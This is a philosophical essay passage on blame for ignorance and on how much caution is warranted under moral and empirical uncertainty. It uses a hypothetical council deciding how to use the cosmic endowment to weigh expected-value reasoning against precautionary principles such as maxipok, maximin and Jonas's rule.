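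One of his more technical objections concerns the rule that it is always wrong to do what might be wrong when a surely permissible option is available. Someone who accepts this rule can never be nearly sure that a risky act is permissible, because the slightest doubt makes the act certainly wrong. This is a good reason to reject the rule, but it does not refute Guerrero, who says only that acting in doubt can be blameworthy, or Moller, who treats doubt as one reason among others.

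Weatherson also argues that no theory can guide people entirely by standards they accept. Suppose the council must either act now or leave the endowment alone forever, and that acting would do ten times as much harm if its theory is wrong as good if it is right. Acting is 90% likely to be the right choice, but its expected value is negative. One rule for moral uncertainty is to choose the option most likely to be right, and another is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The council may be unsure which rule to use, and a philosopher who picks one for it imposes a standard that it might sincerely reject. So every theory has to hold people to some standard they may not accept, but it doesn't follow that the standard should ignore their doubts.

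### Tracing blame back to a knowing fault

Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, is much more forgiving. He argues that a person who acts from ignorance, whether moral or factual, is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, sets out the argument as Rosen developed it in 2004. On this argument, people have duties to ask questions, take notes and stop to think, and they are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from breaking such a duty. But someone who breaks one without realising it is again acting from ignorance, so her blame depends on a still earlier fault. She is therefore to blame only if her ignorance traces back to something she did knowing that she should not.

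The council would therefore be to blame for ruining the endowment only if, for example, a member had left a critic's report unread while fully aware that he ought to read it. Rosen accepts such consequences. He thinks an ancient slaveholder was blameless if he had never heard anyone question slavery and had thought about morality as much as other people had. Pascal had mocked a similar Jesuit doctrine, under which people who sinned with a troubled conscience would be damned while those who never thought of God would escape.

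If sincere certainty excuses people, a council that had talked itself out of its doubts could have a better excuse than one that admitted them. In an example from Harman, Alice puts a powder in a man's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. She does not know that it is cyanide, but her ignorance does not excuse her, as Rosen later granted. A council with a credence of 0.1 that its plan would be a disaster has less doubt than Alice, but it also knows it is taking a chance.

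Other critics deny that blame requires a knowing fault. William FitzPatrick argues in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from their own vices. Michelle Moody-Adams observed that people who profit from a practice often avoid finding out that it is wrong, without admitting to themselves that they are doing so. Council members who expected to govern the settled galaxies would have a strong motive to do the same.

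The person who acts may also not be the one who caused the ignorance. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) discusses Holly Smith's case of a driver who wrongly leaves his glasses behind and then hits a pedestrian he would otherwise have seen. Smith calls leaving the glasses a "benighting act". The founders of a world government might commit one by destroying every argument against their theory. If councillors a century later read everything that was left and then fixed the use of the endowment, they might be sincere and careful, and much of the blame would belong to the founders.

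### How much inquiry is enough

According to Harman, Rosen expects people to take the precautions an ordinarily prudent person would take. That seems too little for a council deciding for 10^35 people. Guerrero argues that the duty to inquire grows with what is at stake. Jack and Jill both need to know whether anyone lives in an abandoned house, Jack because he is counting the town's residents and Jill because she is about to demolish it. Jack can knock and shout, but Jill may have to check every room, perhaps twice. A quick look might even justify Jill in believing that the house is empty without entitling her to demolish it. The council could likewise have good grounds for its theory, but not good enough to act on it.

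The duty to inquire cannot grow without limit. Guerrero does not blame a man who flips a light switch and, through some wholly obscure chain of causes, gives two people in New York heart attacks. The effort required also depends on what would be lost by inquiring further. Jill risks a life to save a few minutes, so she has little excuse for stopping her inquiry early. For the council, extinction during the delay could be as bad as a mistake, so the case for another year of study depends on whether the mistakes it would probably correct outweigh the risk of waiting.

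### Careful and still wrong

A council could meet this standard and still ruin the endowment. Guerrero describes a president who wants only to do what is right. She consults scientists, lawyers, economists and moral experts, deliberates for as long as she can, and signs a law that does more harm than good for reasons nobody could have foreseen. By the standard Guerrero assumes, she acted wrongly, but she is not to blame. Martin Montminy (2016) reaches a similar result for a different reason. He holds that people are to blame only when they fail to do what they can to act morally.

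Her mistake, though, was about consequences. Nearly everyone would excuse a council that made such a factual mistake after careful inquiry, and Harman's treatment of Anne suggests that she would too. Harman would also have reason to excuse a council that was wrongly convinced, after careful study, that its emulations were conscious, because that mistake is about what the minds are like rather than about what matters.

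Moral mistakes are harder to excuse. Harman thinks that Max would still be to blame if he had thought about morality as much as most people and taken the arguments against him seriously. She says that ethics is difficult and many people who think hard about it still get it wrong, but that they are to blame because they care too little about what in fact matters. Brian Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, adds that moral facts, unlike some ordinary facts, are always accessible in principle, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. But finding those facts may take longer than the council can safely wait.

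Max is a persuasive example partly because his victims are obvious. Guerrero similarly blames the ancient slaveholder because, in Guerrero's view, the wrongness of slavery was not hard to see. A council that filled the galaxies with minds in constant pain, because its theory gave pain no weight, would be like Max. But if a council chose the larger of two populations because it accepted the total view, and the correct view was one with a critical level of 5, it would have made a mistake that the most conscientious philosophers could make. It would be strange to say that its members had not cared enough. They would have acted wrongly in the objective sense, but if they had studied the question for as long as they safely could, it is hard to see what they should feel guilty about.

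## The view that honest expected-value reasoning already calls for caution

Many defenders of expected value think the council needs no special rule against gambling with the endowment. They expect the council to slow down anyway if it is honest about how much harm a mistake would do, how little harm a delay would do, how likely its reasoning is to be flawed and how much it could still learn. Because the calculation has no built-in preference for inaction, it can also show when the council has waited long enough.

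### Why delay costs less than failure

The argument for this view starts from the lives lost while humanity leaves the stars around it unused, a loss that seems to favour haste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that in the Virgo Supercluster alone, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, computers around 10^13 stars could support 10^38 simulated people at a time. Each century of delay then loses about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Even if everyone is biological and an average star supports only 10^10 people, the loss is more than 10^13 lives a second.

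On these figures, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But a delay only postpones the start of something that could last for billions of years, while an existential catastrophe prevents nearly all of it. If the resources in space stay usable for a billion years, starting ten million years late wastes 1% of them, the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing everything. Bostrom therefore holds that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He tells utilitarians to make reducing that risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

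People who care only about those who exist now, or who will exist whatever anyone does, cannot put safety so far ahead of speed. Bostrom thinks there is at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to share in the endowment, perhaps because researchers learn to reverse ageing. Moving slowly and safely might save humanity, but everyone alive today might die of old age first, so someone with this view has to weigh that danger against the danger of extinction.

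The argument also doesn't support delay for its own sake. A delay that doesn't reduce risk loses lives without any benefit, and other disasters can strike in the meantime.

### The rule of maximising the chance of an OK outcome

Bostrom later condensed the argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is easy to use because it doesn't require ranking the OK futures, but *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that it can recommend the worse of two options because it leaves out that ranking.

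In the paper's main example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The government would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse forever, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government because it counts only the 0.01 gained by avoiding extinction, not the 0.05 lost afterwards.

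Ignoring such losses would be reasonable if nearly every likely future were either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom has suggested something like this, on the grounds that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path over time. The paper replies that a dictator whom nobody could remove might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid arguments that could change his mind. Rival groups might also divide up space, and if those that used it well controlled half of it, the future could be about half as good as the best possible one.

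Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarises the paper, defended the rule. One pointed out that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so a few wrong answers do not refute it, and critics would have to show that another guide works better. Another thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. These are good reasons for rival governments to use maxipok, but weaker ones for the council, because it has to decide which values to make permanent.

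### Counting harms and benefits in the same way

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik objects to the popular idea of assuming the worst about anything uncertain until proven otherwise. Suppose a company has tested two new pesticides once each, and only the first looks likely to cause cancer. A regulator who assumed the worst would spend as much on controlling the second as the first. Tomasik would instead assign the first a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and the second a 0.4 chance.

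Assuming the worst can also keep a known danger in use. Bleaching paper with chlorine produces dioxin, a potent carcinogen. If the only substitute were a new chemical that nobody had studied, the rule would give paper mills no reason to switch, even though the new chemical would almost certainly be less harmful.

Tomasik's own method treats harms and benefits alike, but it still favours going slowly with unprecedented technologies. He gives the example of molecular nanotechnology, which would build things at the scale of single molecules. People could use it for billions of years if it works, so they would lose little by starting late, but if it goes wrong, the resulting suffering might never end. He allows that careful people may have to develop safety measures before less careful rivals overtake them, though he would prefer an agreement like those that limit weapons.

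The same reasoning can lead to an unequal burden of proof. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay prompted by the debate over existential risk from AI, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In expected-value terms, a precaution that costs c and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds c/L, so if the loss is a million times the cost, any probability above one in a million is enough.

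Governments already use a form of this test, called cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate at least a 17% chance that one of these will kill five billion people or more within a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

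Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $400 billion would pay for a decade of measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring for new diseases and research on AI safety. They expect these measures to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the benefit, so the case does not depend on concern for future generations.

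The reduction of 0.1 points is a judgement, and on these cautious assumptions the programme would pay for itself only if the reduction were at least about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think that 0.5 points is more realistic. They chose cost-benefit analysis because a policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming could demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. The method is less useful to the council because it values safety by what living people would pay for it, and so gives little reason to reject a plan that killed nobody and filled distant galaxies with unconscious machines.

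### Allowing for flawed arguments

An expected value is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument contains a serious mistake may be far greater.

Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Since A is either true or false, the probability of X is the probability that X happens and A is true, plus the probability that X happens and A is false. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, the first of these is P(X|A) multiplied by P(A), and the second works the same way. The total is therefore:

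P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the report's figure, P(X|A), is 10^-9. The argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then:

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The risk is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total. Allowing for a flaw matters much less for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

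A one in a thousand chance that a safety argument is flawed is probably optimistic. Journals have retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in one large database, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives may depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Many of these errors are too small to overturn a conclusion, and none of the figures directly measures how often safety arguments fail, but they make a rate far below one in a thousand hard to believe.

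Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, modelling and theory. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all right, so if each has a 99% chance of being right given the others, the argument has a 97% chance of being sound.

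Their main case is particle colliders, which some critics feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk from an exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion a year. But the argument took about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Earlier work had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion a year, so in this case correcting the flaw did not reveal a greater danger.

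Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) describes how the grounds for reassurance kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole, but two years later other physicists showed that this one might. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, then argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate. After a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned a new analysis, which appeared in 2008 and relied partly on observations of white dwarf stars. The engineers also made a simple design error, which four reviews missed and which caused one of the collider's magnets to explode in 2007.

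Ord and colleagues praised the 2008 analysis for using several arguments that back one another up, but did not think it was enough. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the analysis had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. The collider has since run without harming the Earth, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low, because the Earth would very probably have survived a one in a thousand risk as well.

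Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but keeping hold of it seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also admit that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the report's figure of 10^-9 at face value, the estimate would still rise to about 10^-7.

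A council that felt almost certain of its theory should correct its credence in the same way. Suppose the theory is 99.99% likely to be right if the council's argument for it is sound. There is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the theory is as likely to be wrong as right. The council's credence should then be 0.95 × 0.9999 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 97.5%, which raises the chance that the theory is wrong from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40. The credence of 0.9 in the council example already includes such corrections.

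### Why the best-looking plan is probably overrated

Even a council whose estimates were right on average would tend to overrate the plan it chose. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explain that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value is likely to pick one they have overestimated. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who chooses it should expect to be disappointed by that much. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their other simulation results, but the general pattern remained, and the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

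They recommend correcting for this by starting from what similar options are usually worth and moving towards the new estimate only as far as its accuracy justifies. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected value is:

m + w(e − m), where w = s²/(s² + r²)

Here m is the average value of similar options, e is the new estimate, s is the standard deviation of the true values, and r is the standard deviation of the errors.

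Suppose plans for settling the galaxies are worth 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The council estimates a radical plan at 70 points, with a standard error of 20, so w is 0.2 and the corrected value is 54. It estimates a more familiar plan at 62, with a standard error of 5, so w is 0.8 and the corrected value is about 60. The familiar plan therefore has the higher expected value, and the ranking changes only because the council understands that plan better.

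This works well for a company that has evaluated hundreds of projects and can check how they turned out. The council has no earlier endowments to learn the average or the spread from, so it would have to guess both. A supporter of the radical plan could defend it by guessing that such plans vary enormously in value, which would leave most of the original estimate intact.

### Option value and the prospect of learning

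Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that a calculation can leave out this value by treating an irreversible choice as if it had to be made now or never.

Suppose a government is thinking of flooding a valley to build a dam. The dam has a 60% chance of bringing a net benefit of $10 million and a 40% chance of causing a net loss of $8 million. Building now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8, or $2.8 million, so it looks worthwhile. But a year of study would show whether the dam would be beneficial, and the government could then build only if it would be. If waiting reduces the benefit to $9 million, the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 9, or $5.4 million. The government gains $2.6 million in expected value by keeping its choice open, even if it has no dislike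 of risk and never assumes the worst.

The prospect of learning does not always favour caution, however. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a good, such as a polluting fuel, whose use today may cause damage later. People learn how severe the damage will be as science advances, so they have a reason to hold back now and keep more options open. But they can also expect to handle the damage better once they know more, which is a reason to hold back less. The prospect of learning leads to earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk.

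Both terms describe u, the benefit people get from consuming an amount c. Risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how much people dislike gambles. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. In a common model, u′ is c^−γ, where a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. Risk aversion is then γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often use values of γ above 1, so the prospect of better science can justify less prevention today in the kind of case for which people proposed the precautionary principle.

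In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich treat irreversibility as a separate reason for caution, alongside people's dislike of unknown probabilities. The council's choice is more like the dam than the fuel, because acting would leave the council no further choice, so it could not use anything it learned afterwards.

### How long the council should wait

In the original version of the example, acting now has an expected value of 0.90. If the council waits T years, humanity survives with probability 0.999^T and the council is then right with probability 0.99. Waiting is therefore better than acting now if:

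0.99 × 0.999^T > 0.90

Taking logarithms gives T < ln(0.90/0.99)/ln(0.999), which is about 95 years. The council should study first if it can reach a credence of 0.99 within that time, and otherwise act now. Almost all the expected loss from waiting comes from the risk of extinction, because 95 years is less than a ten-millionth of a billion years.

In the harsher version, acting now is worth only 0.80. Acting after study is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 if humanity survives, so waiting T years is better if 0.98 × 0.999^T > 0.80, which holds for up to about 203 years. A council that is already 99% sure, and could reach 99.9%, has much less to gain from waiting. In the original version, it should wait no more than about 9 years.

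| | Value of acting now | Value of acting after study, if humanity survives | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.90 | 0.99 | about 95 years |
| Harsher version | 0.80 | 0.98 | about 203 years |
| Original version, with credence rising from 99% to 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.999 | about 9 years |
| Wrong theory makes the future worth −9 | 0 | 0.90 | no limit |

In the last row, acting now is no better than extinction, so any wait that ends in a credence of 0.99 is worth accepting. If a wrong theory made the future worth less than −99, the council should not act even after study. Neither result depends on a precautionary principle.

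Maxipok would give the wrong answer here. It counts extinction and a future full of suffering as equal failures, so by this rule the council should wait at most 95 years, however bad the suffering was.

The results are very sensitive to the yearly risk of extinction. At 1% a year, the limit in the original version falls to about 9 years, and at 0.01% it rises to about 950. Nobody knows the real risk well enough to choose between these figures. If the council learns gradually, it can decide one year at a time. At a credence of 0.9 and a yearly risk of 0.1%, another year of study is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 0.09 percentage points, or 0.04 in the harsher version. The council then doesn't have to predict a century of philosophical progress, although it may find even one year's progress hard to measure.

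A more serious difficulty is that the council supplies its own credence. If the evidence supports 0.9 but the council believes 0.99, it will accept at most 9 years of study when it should accept up to 95. Overconfidence therefore shortens the period in which the council might discover its error. Study is also worth nothing if the council would carry out its original plan whatever it learned.

### Comparing what different moral theories have at stake

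Some of the council's doubt is about morality. Harman and Weatherson would tell it to ignore that doubt, but many philosophers would have it weigh moral theories as it weighs other possibilities. The council would calculate each option's expected value, using its credences in the theories as probabilities.

In the earlier choice between a large population with poor lives and a small one with very good lives, the two populations were worth 2 × 10^35 and 0.8 × 10^35 on the total view, and −3 × 10^35 and 0.75 × 10^35 on the view with a critical level of 5. A council with a credence of 0.9 in the total view and 0.1 in the critical-level view calculates an expected value of 1.5 × 10^35 for the large population and about 0.8 × 10^35 for the small one, so it should choose the large population. If its credence in the total view is below about 76%, it should choose the small one, even if it still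 thinks the total view is probably right. The critical-level view has more influence than its share of the credence because the difference in value between the two populations is larger on that view.

This calculation assumes that a unit of welfare matters equally on both views, which is plausible because they differ only about where to set zero. Finding a common unit is much harder when one theory values only pleasure and the other also values knowledge or fairness. A plan might be bad on the first theory because it loses a billion units of pleasure and bad on the second because it is deeply unfair, but neither theory contains an exchange rate between the two kinds of badness.

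*Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways to put theories on a common scale. The "range" method makes the gap in value between the best and worst possible outcomes equal across theories. The "best-zero" method equalises the gap between the best outcome and one with no value. Others equalise the gap between the worst outcome and zero, the variance of value across outcomes, or the difference between two chosen outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe.

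The choice of method can change the decision. To apply the first two methods to the population example, suppose the only possible outcomes are the large population, the small population and an empty universe with a value of zero.

| How the council sets the units | Credence in the total view needed to favour the large population |
|---|---|
| A unit of welfare counts equally on both views | about 76% |
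| Range | 62.5% |
| Best-zero | about 89% |

A council that was 80% sure of the total view would create the large population under the first two methods and the small one under the third. Philosophers have not agreed on which method to use. Some methods also give a theory more weight just because more would be at stake if it were true, so a theory the council thinks very unlikely could determine how the whole endowment is used if those stakes were high enough.

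## The view that some outcomes must not be risked

Maximizing expected value sometimes means running a real risk of disaster. In the harsher version of the council example, where a wrong theory fills the endowment with suffering, a council that needed 250 years of study to reach 99% confidence would maximize expected value by acting now, despite a 10% chance of a future worth −1. Some philosophers, lawyers and risk analysts think no potential gain could justify such a risk. They have proposed rules under which people should avoid the worst outcomes even when taking the risk has the higher expected value.

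### Refusing to bet humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known version of this view in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. In the essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that earlier moral philosophers assumed that the human condition was fixed and that people's actions had a limited reach. Because modern technology can alter human beings and damage the whole planet, he thought people have a duty to seek knowledge as great as their power. Since their knowledge will usually fall short, they also need a rule for acting without it.

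*A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) quotes Jonas's instruction to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". A stricter formulation, which appears in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, says that nobody may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole". In Manson's three-part form, the damage is the loss of humanity's existence or essence, the knowledge condition is a well-grounded possibility of disaster rather than a mere fearful fantasy, and the remedy is not to take the risk. When hopes and fears are equally well grounded, Jonas would have people "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

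One objection to Jonas's rule is that people who always favour pessimistic evidence will end up with false beliefs. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, replies that the rule is about what to do, not what to believe. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance that a house will burn down at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks the first adviser is 60% likely to be right. Insurance that would be worth $500,000 after a fire costs $200 a year. It is worth $50 a year on the first adviser's figure and $500 on the second's. The weighted average is about $230, which is more than the insurance costs, so the owner should buy it even though she thinks it is probably a waste of money.

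This is ordinary expected-value reasoning. Rendall thinks it can justify Jonas's rule because gambles with humanity's survival would so rarely pass an honest calculation that people do better to rule them out than to assess each one. This defence makes the rule a safeguard against miscalculation, which is less than Jonas wanted. It would give a council little reason to follow the rule if the council had good reason to trust its calculations.

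The word "essence" also makes Jonas's rule hard to limit. It lets him object to a plan that would keep people alive but turn them into something no longer human, which a rule against extinction alone would allow. But almost any radical change might threaten the essence of humanity under someone's definition of it, and Jonas counted even nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. Rendall would restrict the rule to a few dangers whose causes are well understood, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change.

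The council could not obey Jonas just by waiting, because each year of delay puts humanity's existence at risk. Its members chose the delay and knew the odds, so it is hard to accept the defense they might offer, that his rule covers only the hazards of action and that a council that waits is not the one taking the risk.

In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) reject such bets for a different reason, which is that the risk falls on people who have not agreed to it. They don't think good decisions always put safety before gains, since heroes do the opposite. They borrow an example from Petrenko and McArthur, who say that someone may play Russian roulette with his own head but not with another person's, even if the chance of killing her is one in many millions. But the lack of consent does not tell the council which option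 to take, because nobody born later agreed to the plan, and most people alive now may not have agreed to the risk of extinction during a delay.

### Judging an option by its worst outcome

Maximin is the rule to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with one option that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It would still select the first if the second were 99% likely to pay 15, even though the expected values would then be about 7 and 15.

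John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only in special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner builds on Rawls's conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He would apply maximin only if:

1. the decision maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
2. she cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin can guarantee;
3. the options that maximin rejects have outcomes she could not accept; and
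4. all the outcomes considered are realistic.

The council in the example fails the first condition because it has probabilities, though a real council probably would not have them. It meets the third and fourth because galaxies full of suffering are unacceptable and a 10% chance of them is realistic. The second condition is the hardest to judge. Suppose the council could guarantee a few star systems of free and happy people by leaving everything else untouched forever. Someone who thinks that value levels off might be content with this, but someone who thinks that value grows with the resources put to good use would see it as giving up nearly everything. Whether Gardiner's principle applies therefore depends on a moral question that the council may be unsure about.

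Jonathan Aldred takes the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. On this reading, a council that held this view of vast suffering would meet the condition even if it cared a great deal about gains. Other critics doubt that any single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) compares several practices in navigation and argues that no one can rank them as stronger or weaker versions of one principle.

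People who agree to avoid the worst can still disagree about what that means. In an example from Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and a chemical might save it. The lake might also recover without help or die anyway. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's side effects on land animals count as −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is therefore −17, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin selects doing nothing. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best result that another choice would have had in the same circumstances. Doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding the chemical, while adding it could turn out only 5 worse than doing nothing, so this rule selects adding it.

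Minimax regret favours waiting if study can only correct the council's mistakes. Acting now could give −1 where waiting would have given 1, a regret of 2. Waiting has a maximum regret of 1, from losing a future worth 1 through extinction. If study might also lead the council to reject a true theory, waiting has a maximum regret of 2 too, and the options tie.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent critic of strong precautionary principles, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he argues for precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people often underrate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. Only the third calls for a rule other than maximizing expected value, since the first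 two are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on the result.

Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest measures that achieve the safety they are aiming for. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, this does not require the safety to be worth what it costs. A related principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends paying to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later. But Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A damage condition that mentions irreversibility therefore has to specify what would be lost for good and why that loss matters.

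The paper *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes three situations in which eliminating the worst case can be a serious mistake: it may impose high risks and costs, rule out a huge benefit or "miracle", or create new risks that nobody can measure. The council could face all three, since a long delay risks extinction, might prevent an excellent future, and might expose humanity to dangers nobody has yet imagined.

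### Repeated risks of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve their principle for systemic harm, which can spread through a whole system and destroy it. They would forbid any action that might cause such harm until its proposer shows with near-certainty that it is safe. They recommend ordinary risk management for everything else. Their test is whether the harm can spread, and they hardly consider its probability. They would therefore apply ordinary risk management to a small number of nuclear power stations, because an accident could be terrible but would stay fairly local. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which no one could recall.

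| Principle | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Loss of humanity's existence or essence | A well-grounded possibility | Refuse the bet |
| Gardiner | An outcome no one could accept | A realistic threat without reliable probabilities | Choose the option with the best worst case |
| Sunstein | Catastrophe | A possible worst case, especially one without known probabilities | Take precautions by the cheapest effective means |
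| Taleb and colleagues | Systemic and irreversible ruin | Suspicion of harm without near-certainty of safety | Forbid the action until its proposer proves it safe |

The argument for treating ruin differently comes from the mathematics of gambling. A gambler who loses everything cannot play the next round, so ruin is an "absorbing barrier", a state that nobody leaves. If each round carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n rounds is:

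(1 − p)^n

If each round carries an independent risk p of ruin, the chance of surviving n rounds is (1 − p)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows, however small p is. With a 1% risk, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. Taleb and colleagues use a risk of one in ten thousand, at which the chance of survival falls to about 37% after 10,000 rounds.

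When a risk is repeated, its expected value can look misleadingly good. Suppose a gambler stakes all her money each round, with a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything. After 100 rounds, her expected wealth is about 5,000 times her starting wealth, but she has a 63% chance of having nothing. If she kept playing, she would almost certainly lose everything eventually.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This follows mathematically only if the exposures continue without limit and the risk does not shrink fast enough. If the first risk is 1% and each later one is half the one before, the chance of surviving an endless series of them is about 98%. So a society might reasonably accept one risk to reduce those that follow.

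They also argue that because ruin lasts forever, its harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. But the endowment is enormous rather than infinite. If its loss did count as infinite, the careful option would also have an infinite expected loss, since it too carries some chance of ruin. The argument from repetition does not depend on the harm being infinite.

### A decision taken only once

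The council acts only once, so if its theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of failure stays at 10% and does not grow towards certainty through repetition. Taleb and colleagues anticipate this reply, arguing that anyone who finds a one-off risk reasonable will find the next one reasonable too, and will eventually be ruined by a series of exceptions.

This is a good answer when humanity faces a series of such decisions, for example about altered viruses, new weapons and powerful AI systems. But it supports a limit on total risk rather than a ban on every risk. To keep the combined risk from a hundred decisions at 1%, people could accept about 0.01% on each. A decision that settled the whole endowment might be the last in the series, in which case people would not need to save any of the allowed risk for later decisions.

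Waiting repeats the risk every year. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years of delay and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. The mathematics of ruin is therefore a stronger argument against putting the decision off indefinitely than against acting once.

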